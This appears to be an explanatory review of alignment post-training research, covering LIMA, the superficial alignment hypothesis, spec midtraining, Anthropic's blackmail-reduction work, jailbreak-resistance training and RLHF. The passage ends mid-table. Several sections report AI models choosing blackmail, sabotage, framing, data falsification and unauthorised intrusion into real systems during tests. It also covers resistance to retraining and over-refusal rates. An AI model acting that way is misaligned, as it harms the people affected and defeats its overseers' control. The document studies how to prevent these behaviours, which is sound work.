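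Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new requests, 230 from a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit, and chose the better answer or called neither significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written answers. The researchers then read 50 of LIMA's answers and found half of them excellent and six inadequate. On 20 requests unlike anything in the training data, nine answers were excellent and four were inadequate.

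### What 300 comparisons can show

A sample of 300 gives a margin of error of between five and six percentage points. That is small enough to establish that, more often than not, people found LIMA's answers at least as good as DaVinci003's and preferred GPT-4's to LIMA's. The 43% figure for LIMA against GPT-4 includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases.

The comparison with DaVinci003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models differed in pretraining as well as post-training. LLaMA 65B may have been the better base for these requests. A clean test would have applied RLHF to LLaMA 65B too. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who wrote the training and test requests had been in close contact and shared some assumptions.

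A test of 300 answers can also miss rare failures. More often than not, it would miss a fault that occurs once in 500 answers. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile request could often produce a weak answer.

A model can also have a higher win rate while getting fewer answers right, because a win rate measures how often a judge chooses a model's answers, not how often they are correct. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The copy trained on maths solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA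 copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about facts, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

### Which demonstrations help

Zhou and colleagues tested their recipe on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all explain how to do something, though the two sites also differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not improve it.

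A few examples of the right kind could make a large difference. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in six of ten test conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. They reasoned that 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have had the ability already.

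A much larger study supports the finding on quantity but not the one on careful selection. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. They drew equal samples from ten datasets and tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1,000. But the LIMA data gave no substantial gain over random samples of the same size from Alpaca and UltraChat, another machine-written set. The FLAN data made models worse on most benchmarks.

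The best predictor of success was perplexity, ahead of the length of the examples and their similarity in topic to the benchmark. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Datasets with low perplexity under the base model tended to produce the largest gains. Harada and colleagues suggest that a model has less to learn and unlearn from text to which it already assigns a high probability. If so, the best demonstrations may differ from one model to another.

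### Thirteen refusals

Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful or malicious requests, and in each the researchers had refused all or part of the request and explained why. The test set contained 30 sensitive requests, and LIMA handled 80% of them safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance. It did worst when the request only implied the bad intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog without raising suspicion, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

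With so few requests, the true rates are uncertain. The 80% could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and the six out of ten anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Later results on other models are worse. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave harmful requests to several versions of Llama-2-7B. Meta's fully tuned chat model had a harm score of 1.00, the base model 3.84 and a version tuned on the LIMA data 4.63. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a model tuned on the LIMA data learns to do what users ask, but 13 refusals among 1,000 examples are too few for it to learn when not to. URIAL, the prompt whose three examples include one refusal, lowered the 7B model's score to 1.29.

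### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question as an exam paper, a forum argument or a helpful reply, and fine-tuning, on this account, trains it to give the helpful reply. A small set of examples should then be enough, since a format takes much less teaching than knowledge does.

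Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama-2-7B, averaged over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5 to 7% of tokens ranked below third place. These tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". When a user asked about dog breeds, the base model would also have written the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

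Changing a small share of tokens can change the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Lin and colleagues measured how often the base model agrees with the tuned model when given the tuned model's answer so far, not how closely the two match when the base model writes alone. The base model's first choice differed at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would diverge from the tuned model's answer after about five tokens. In practice it diverges sooner, because the differences cluster at the start.

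In an example from Chen and colleagues, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model starts with the heading "Solution", adds up the three prices and gets $203. The chat model starts with "To find the total cost", works out the cost of each item and correctly gets $694. The first token leads the two models to different calculations. Another shifted token, near the end, has nothing to do with style. Given the correct working up to that point, the base model would have written an 8 where the chat model wrote the 6 in $694.

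A low count of changed tokens also doesn't show that the changes are simple. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which 5% of moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. They therefore tested how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions.

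In the first experiment, they trained on LIMA's answers without the questions. Such training can show a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which question. Llama-2-7B trained this way won 43.3% of comparisons against the same model trained on questions and answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%. The base model could evidently match answers to questions already. Given a question, it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the answer to another question 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. But it gave both answers a lower probability than the kind of text it would normally write.

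They then trained models on one task each. A model trained only on maths problems won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. Asked how the US states got their names, these models gave ordinary explanations without poetry or equations. A model trained on chess games, however, answered almost everything with chess moves.

The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each next word $w$, after the text $x$, by a factor from three hand-written rules:

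$$p(w\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words, making some, such as "I" and "should", less likely. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, ten times its rate without them. The training experiments were repeated on OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, to reduce the chance that such data explained the results, which were much the same. A base model therefore needs little change to follow instructions in some fashion, but more to follow them well, since all the methods that did not use LIMA's answers lost about three-quarters of comparisons or more.

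### How much more than style

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 4, 16 times as many examples would double the score. Gains under such a law shrink but continue past 1,000 examples. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

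This can be reconciled with the finding of Harada and colleagues that 20,000 examples were no better than 1,000. Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, whereas Harada and colleagues judged each dataset by a broad range of benchmarks. More data on a task can improve a model at that task without making it a better assistant in general.

Chen and colleagues tried to extract the superficial part of alignment and measure it. A language model turns its input into a list of numbers $h$, layer by layer, and a final matrix $W$ converts $h$ into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept all the earlier layers of the base model as they were and trained only a correction to the last step,

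$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}},$$

so that its predictions came as close as possible to the chat model's. The correction can change which words the model favours, but not how it processes the text. It reproduced all of the chat model's gains in safety and avoidance of toxic language. On average it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. For the bakery problem, the corrected base model set out the steps properly and then added them up to $894. It had acquired the chat model's manner without its arithmetic.

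Whether this measures superficiality depends on whether superficial changes have to sit in the last layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason why they should. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

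$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so the measure puts prompting and fine-tuning on one scale. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

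On GSM8K, the unmodified base models solved at most 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Base models needed far more information to reach their best results. Olmo3-7B needed about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and about 3 megabytes for instruction following, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, the models needed less than a kilobyte to reach the same performance. Part of this drop may come from training data for both benchmarks, which the models' makers had included in post-training.

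Vergara-Browne and colleagues can thus accept the results of Raghavendra and colleagues without giving up the hypothesis, because a task that takes little information to do well may take a great deal to do as well as possible. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score in mathematics from 58.4% to 82.8%, a level that none of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs reached from the base model, so it is hard to defend calling that part of the improvement "superficial".

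*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared language models' answers with those of probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. It scored both by $d'$, which is 0 for guessing, positive for correct discrimination and negative when answers tend to be reversed. On one task, judging negated statements such as "The city of X is not in Y", the probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, with the maximum $d'$ of 4.54. The answers of the base model of Apertus, an open model, had a $d'$ of −0.88, which rose to 4.54 after SFT. The base model already represented whether the statements were true, and SFT changed how it used that information to answer.

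Training can also make such a readout worse. When Laubrock asked models whether a German text came from a person or an AI, the probes again did well, but post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average. He regards the results as partial support for the hypothesis. The models' representation of the text mostly survived post-training, but the changes involved early and middle layers, whereas the experiment of Chen and colleagues confined them by design to the last step before the output. Harada and colleagues also found that changes in the middle layers were most closely associated with better performance.

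### What this means for rewards

If a base model can already produce every answer a user might want, training only has to make the good ones more likely, which RLHF does. The exact solution to the RLHF objective only rescales existing probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The hypothesis that the base model already has the answers therefore fits RLHF as well as SFT and gives no reason to prefer either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the similar point that very good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only amplify what is already there.

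The hypothesis implies that a developer who has good answers to the relevant kinds of request can get a base model to write similar ones without a reward, but those answers may still be hard to obtain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program and leave out the work of finding it, and even a short program can be hard to find. Using a reward is one way to search. LIMA's researchers searched using Stack Exchange users' votes and their own reading, and they say that constructing such examples takes significant effort and is hard to scale up.

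A model can also draw the wrong lesson from correct examples. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, and the model became very good at telling human from AI-written news, with a $d'$ of 4.28. On short chat messages its $d'$ was −0.58, worse than guessing, because the features that suggest AI authorship in news suggest human authorship in chat. Probes could still tell human from AI-written chat messages, so the model had the knowledge it needed but had learned a rule that failed outside news.

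## The view that demonstrations must teach reasons

A model can learn a rule from supervised fine-tuning that fits its examples but fails elsewhere, as Laubrock's model did when it went from news to chat messages. If two rules give the same answer to every request in the training data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is equally low whichever one the model follows. Which one it adopts depends on what it had learned before, and the developer finds out only when the model gets a request for which the two rules give different answers.

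Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to accept being switched off, and trains it on a thousand polite acceptances. These examples are equally consistent with a model that respects its operators' right to decide and one that has only learned to answer this kind of message politely. The second model may behave quite differently if it finds out about the shutdown by reading somebody's email. On this view, the training data should therefore include the reasons for the behaviour, either in the answers or in documents that the model reads before it sees any answers.

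### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a toy example of the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their demonstrations were chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could infer from these that it likes affordable things, that it likes American things, or only that it likes cream cheese. A model spec is a developer's statement of how its model should behave and why. The researchers wrote two, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. They generated documents discussing each spec, trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on each set, and then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

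The copies generalised differently. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on generated articles, stories and essays about how a model should think and act is called synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the first demonstrations.

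A model that has read a great many documents in praise of affordability might prefer cheap art without ever seeing a cheese chat. Li and colleagues found that the documents had a weaker effect without the chats, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got less consistent results when they repeated the experiment on six models. Let $T_{dc}$ be how strongly a model shows the value, with $d=1$ if it had the documents and $c=1$ if it had the cheese chats. They calculated

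$$(T_{11}-T_{01}) - (T_{10}-T_{00}),$$

which is positive if the documents do more in combination with the chats than without them. Six models and two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had one of the largest effects for American values (0.16) and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo had the reverse. Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code, so the copy is approximate. Still, it seems that documents can determine what a model takes from ambiguous demonstrations, but that on small models this often fails.

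### Two earlier methods

Developers had trained models on written principles before. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They gave it harmful requests, then had it criticise its answers using a written principle and rewrite them, usually several times. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. They left the critiques out of the training data, so the model was trained on better answers without the arguments that had led to them.

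In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a model compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and a second model learned from those choices to score answers. Crowd workers found the supervised model less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than a model trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then made the supervised model less harmful than any of these.

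Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI put the reasons into the training data in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). Their method is for models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI showed the model the safety rules relevant to a request and let it work out how they applied. A second model judged the results, and OpenAI fine-tuned on the best chains of thought and answers, with the rules removed from the prompt. This is much like context distillation with a quality filter, and reinforcement learning followed here too. When the researchers used safety data only in fine-tuning or only in reinforcement learning, the results fell between those of no safety training and those of the full method.

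In both papers, supervised training on principles helped, and reinforcement learning added to the gain. But neither comparison varied the reasons while keeping the decisions the same, so neither could show how much the reasons contributed.

### Answers that explain the choice

Anthropic came closer to such a comparison when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. In its agentic misalignment tests, Claude 4 models sometimes chose the harmful option, and prohibitions in the prompt had reduced blackmail without ending it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. When put in charge of an email account, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic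 story and to act as AIs in such stories do. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites evidence that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not taken the harmful option. Although every example showed the right decision in nearly the same situation as the test, the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their score from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF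 worked even less well.

The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt the model used when generating the training data, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The answers reached the same decisions as before but now discussed the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%.

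Two published transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It writes at length about the safety faults the rival misses, then declines to sabotage it in a few words. In the other, written with the instructions, an AI is judged by an unfair performance measure and could alter the data. It reasons that this would falsify records, and decides to document the problem and object through the proper channels.

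| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right decision | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

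The most surprising result is that three million tokens of advice data did as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only has to talk it through. The assistant has no tools, faces no threat and can't blackmail anyone. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network before a human has to approve. The assistant won't name a threshold, but explains why the grid's operators and executives should make that decision, asks whether the lessons of an earlier blackout have been learned, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

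Claude models produced these conversations in a series of steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its equivalent of a model spec, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that bears on a section.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the message and rewrite it to sound more like a real person.
5. Write an answer under instructions to follow the constitution.
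6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out step 4 made little difference (the rate was 2%), but leaving out step 6 raised the rate to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The demonstrations therefore have to be very good. This result doesn't prove that the reasons make them good, because a rewrite can also correct bad advice, change the tone or remove a careless concession. The comparison on scenarios like the test is better evidence for the reasons, because both sets of answers contained the right decision and the gap remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Even so, the extra instructions may have changed more than the reasoning.

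Another drawback of training on scenarios close to the test was that it improved the test score more than the model's general behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated audit.

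### Practice at correcting bad reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's private chain of thought in all the fine-tuning data for these experiments, so the reasons appeared in the answer itself. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained the chain of thought to make models resist jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get around safety training. They trained two open 14-billion-parameter reasoning models on 5,000 safety examples and 1,000 ordinary ones.

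For each request $x$, they put a set of safety and helpfulness rules in the prompt. They also started the model's chain of thought for it with a flawed passage $\hat z$, taken from what the model had written without the rules, so that it had to notice the error and change course. If it still gave a harmful answer, they tried again with a hint that the request was harmful and the reasoning so far might be wrong. A separate classifier kept the examples in which the model refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones. The researchers then took away the rules and trained the original model on the remaining reasoning $z$ and answer $y$:

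$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat z,z,y)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(z,y\mid x,\hat z).$$

The flawed passage appears only as context, so the model learns to recover from it without learning to write it. The trained model then generated the data for another round.

After two rounds, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B gave harmless answers to 93.6% of requests, averaged over six jailbreak tests, up from 21.9%. The average was 84.4% with the rules in the prompt and 81.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on rule-guided answers. Qwen3-14B reached 95.8%, compared with 83.8% with the rules in the prompt and 87.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the advantage came from requests in code or cipher, where a model has to work out what it is being asked before it can apply any rule. Methods that removed the reasoning scored only 58.9% and 25.0% on the two models.

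The training also carried over from single questions to a test of agents with tools, where Qwen3-14B's safety score rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. It required a classifier to judge every answer, but no reinforcement learning. The reasoning could also come from another model. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gave 92.9%, almost the same result as using its own reasoning.

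A model trained on safety rules may apply them too broadly and refuse harmless requests. Wu and colleagues' first model refused 11.6% of requests in two tests for needless refusals. The figure rose to 15.9% when they left the helpfulness rules out of the prompt during data generation, while safety hardly changed. The model evidently learned to balance the rules it reasoned about, not just to be cautious.

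### Documents and stories about the model

Chats work less well than documents for teaching a model about itself. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about Claude's constitution into questions and answers and trained separate models on each format. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suspect that a base model has already learned to pick up facts from documents, whereas a chat may teach it only that the assistant tends to say such things.

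To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote documents of each subtype and revised them using the constitution. Some criticized the constitution, as some real writing about it would. The researchers also added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, with narration that describes the AIs' thoughts as well as their actions. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail.

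Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the models' blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the amount of text grew, up to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other harmful choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the mixture. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' attention to psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have been enough. The models also didn't fully identify with the character they had read about, since they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they think.

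Li and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, first on documents about a spec and then on demonstrations in the form of simple one-question chats. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In agentic misalignment tests, the share of harmful choices fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Without the documents, training on chats with a written chain of thought, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

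Since the rival method also trained on reasoning, these results are better evidence about where to put the reasons than about whether to include them. Training on documents and then on chats without a chain of thought also beat training on chats with one. That would be useful to developers who prefer not to train the chain of thought because they want to read it for signs of trouble.

The documents' advantage shrank with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many chats to do as well. On Qwen3, training on chats with a chain of thought took about ten times as many examples to do as well, but it caught up when given enough of them, and both methods came close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations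 needed, although a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

Li and colleagues also tested whether explanations are better than rules. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, broke them into detailed subrules. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful choices than the bare rules. Explanations were better than subrules at stopping a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. This reinterpretation appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's reasoning with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The gap between 12% and 2% is good evidence that reasons help more than detail alone, but a developer who can't explain a rule can still gain by spelling it out.

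### When later training pulls the other way

A developer's post-training data will contain some bad examples, and reinforcement learning may reward things the spec doesn't cover. Baines and colleagues examined both problems. They first measured Li and colleagues' released models and got rates of harmful choices similar to those originally reported, 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. They then retrained Qwen2.5 with the documents, but replaced 2% of the demonstrations with answers that went against the spec. Harmful choices rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still gave considerable protection, since the same 2% led to a rate of 65% without them. With 20% bad examples, the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training but still lower than without the documents. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

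A larger experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work, and others described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on one set of documents or the other, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. In this experiment, the documents did determine how the models generalised from ambiguous demonstrations. But when 164 of the demonstrations favoured price over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation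 about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

The models also often failed to follow rules that the documents covered but the demonstrations left out. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such charter rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without the documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing a clerk apply them. In a similar test with an imaginary programming language, "Python 4", GLM-4.5-Air learned four rules from documents alone and used them in 75% of the problems that called for them. After about a thousand demonstrations of four other rules, that share fell to 50%.

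Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the charter and Python 4 experiments test whether a model acts on rules it has read about, whereas Li and colleagues hope that a model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do where no rule applies. Someone who understood why the charter prefers crews with fewer voyages still couldn't work out how it breaks ties, and no reason connects Python 4's double semicolons with its capitalised AND. The reply doesn't apply to the Qwen2.5 result, where the spec was full of reasons and a small share of bad demonstrations still did a lot of damage.

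The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and ran reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout the run, and scores continued to improve. They also found that harmlessness training improved scores on the blackmail tests faster when they added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to some chats, even though the tools were useless for the task. A wider range of training situations may therefore provide some of the benefit that this view credits to reasons.

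OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less favourable result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that choose badly. Both then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but they scored about the same on most conversational tests. In tests as agents, they did no better or worse on average than a model trained on neither set of documents. Blackmail was an exception, where the copy trained on good examples did better. Anthropic reports its largest gains on that same test, so those gains may not be typical.

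The two companies used different documents, and their reinforcement learning differed even more. Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI rewarded correct solutions. Baines and colleagues' clerks fit this pattern. When reinforcement learning replaced supervised demonstrations, with a reward still compatible with both motives, the charter documents shifted a Gemma 4 model's choices by 8 percentage points instead of 34. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. So far, the effect of documents has lasted when the later reward encouraged the same behavior and faded when the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

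Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios. This led to gains on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when users tried to undo them. Training a model on reasons is therefore not the only way to get behaviour that generalises.

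### From fictional tests to real systems

Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a substitute for good reinforcement learning. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage it, and they say that developers must also make the rewards consistent with the constitution. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests, was trained with a combination of documents, high-quality demonstrations and varied reinforcement learning. The tests cover a small number of invented situations in which the wrong choice is fairly easy to recognise.

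Real failures can look different. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had already disclosed three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is awkward for this view because a model that has learned to give ethical reasons can also give bad reasons for what it was going to do anyway.

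Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reported training that generalised unusually well. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues picked out the interventions that generalised best and say they don't fully understand why these worked.

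Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments exactly, because Anthropic has not released the base models, but they could run a better-controlled version on open ones. They would take the rewritten advice and produce a second set of answers with the same recommendations, length and tone, but with neutral detail in place of the reasons, then train a model on each set. If both sets reduced harmful choices equally, the benefit would come from the care that went into the answers, and developers would not need to worry about the reasons. If only the original set worked, the view would have the direct support it now lacks. The researchers could then put both models through reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, with no reward for good conduct, to see whether the difference lasts under the conditions in which OpenAI's documents lost most of their effect.

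## The view that comparisons carry what demonstrations cannot

Demonstrations, with or without reasons, are limited by the ability of whoever writes them, but people can often judge an answer better than they can write one. Someone who can't write a decent sonnet may easily pick the better of two, and preference data let a developer train a model on that judgment. Two further arguments for this view are that demonstrations don't show a model what to avoid, and that where many answers are acceptable, SFT gives each of them the same weight, even if any reader could rank them.

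### A worked example

Suppose a developer has many demonstrations for a single request, and a judge scores their quality correctly. Of these, 60% score 5, 30% score 7 and 10% score 9. SFT trains the model to reproduce this mix, which has a mean score of 6.0. Although the training data includes excellent answers, the model writes one only 10% of the time.

Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO instead multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With $\beta = 1$, the three groups end up in the proportions

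$$0.6\,e^5 : 0.3\,e^7 : 0.1\,e^9 \;\approx\; 0.6 : 2.2 : 5.5.$$

That is about 7%, 27% and 66%, with a mean of about 8.2.

| Training | Quality 5 | Quality 7 | Quality 9 | Mean | KL from the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.0 | 0 |
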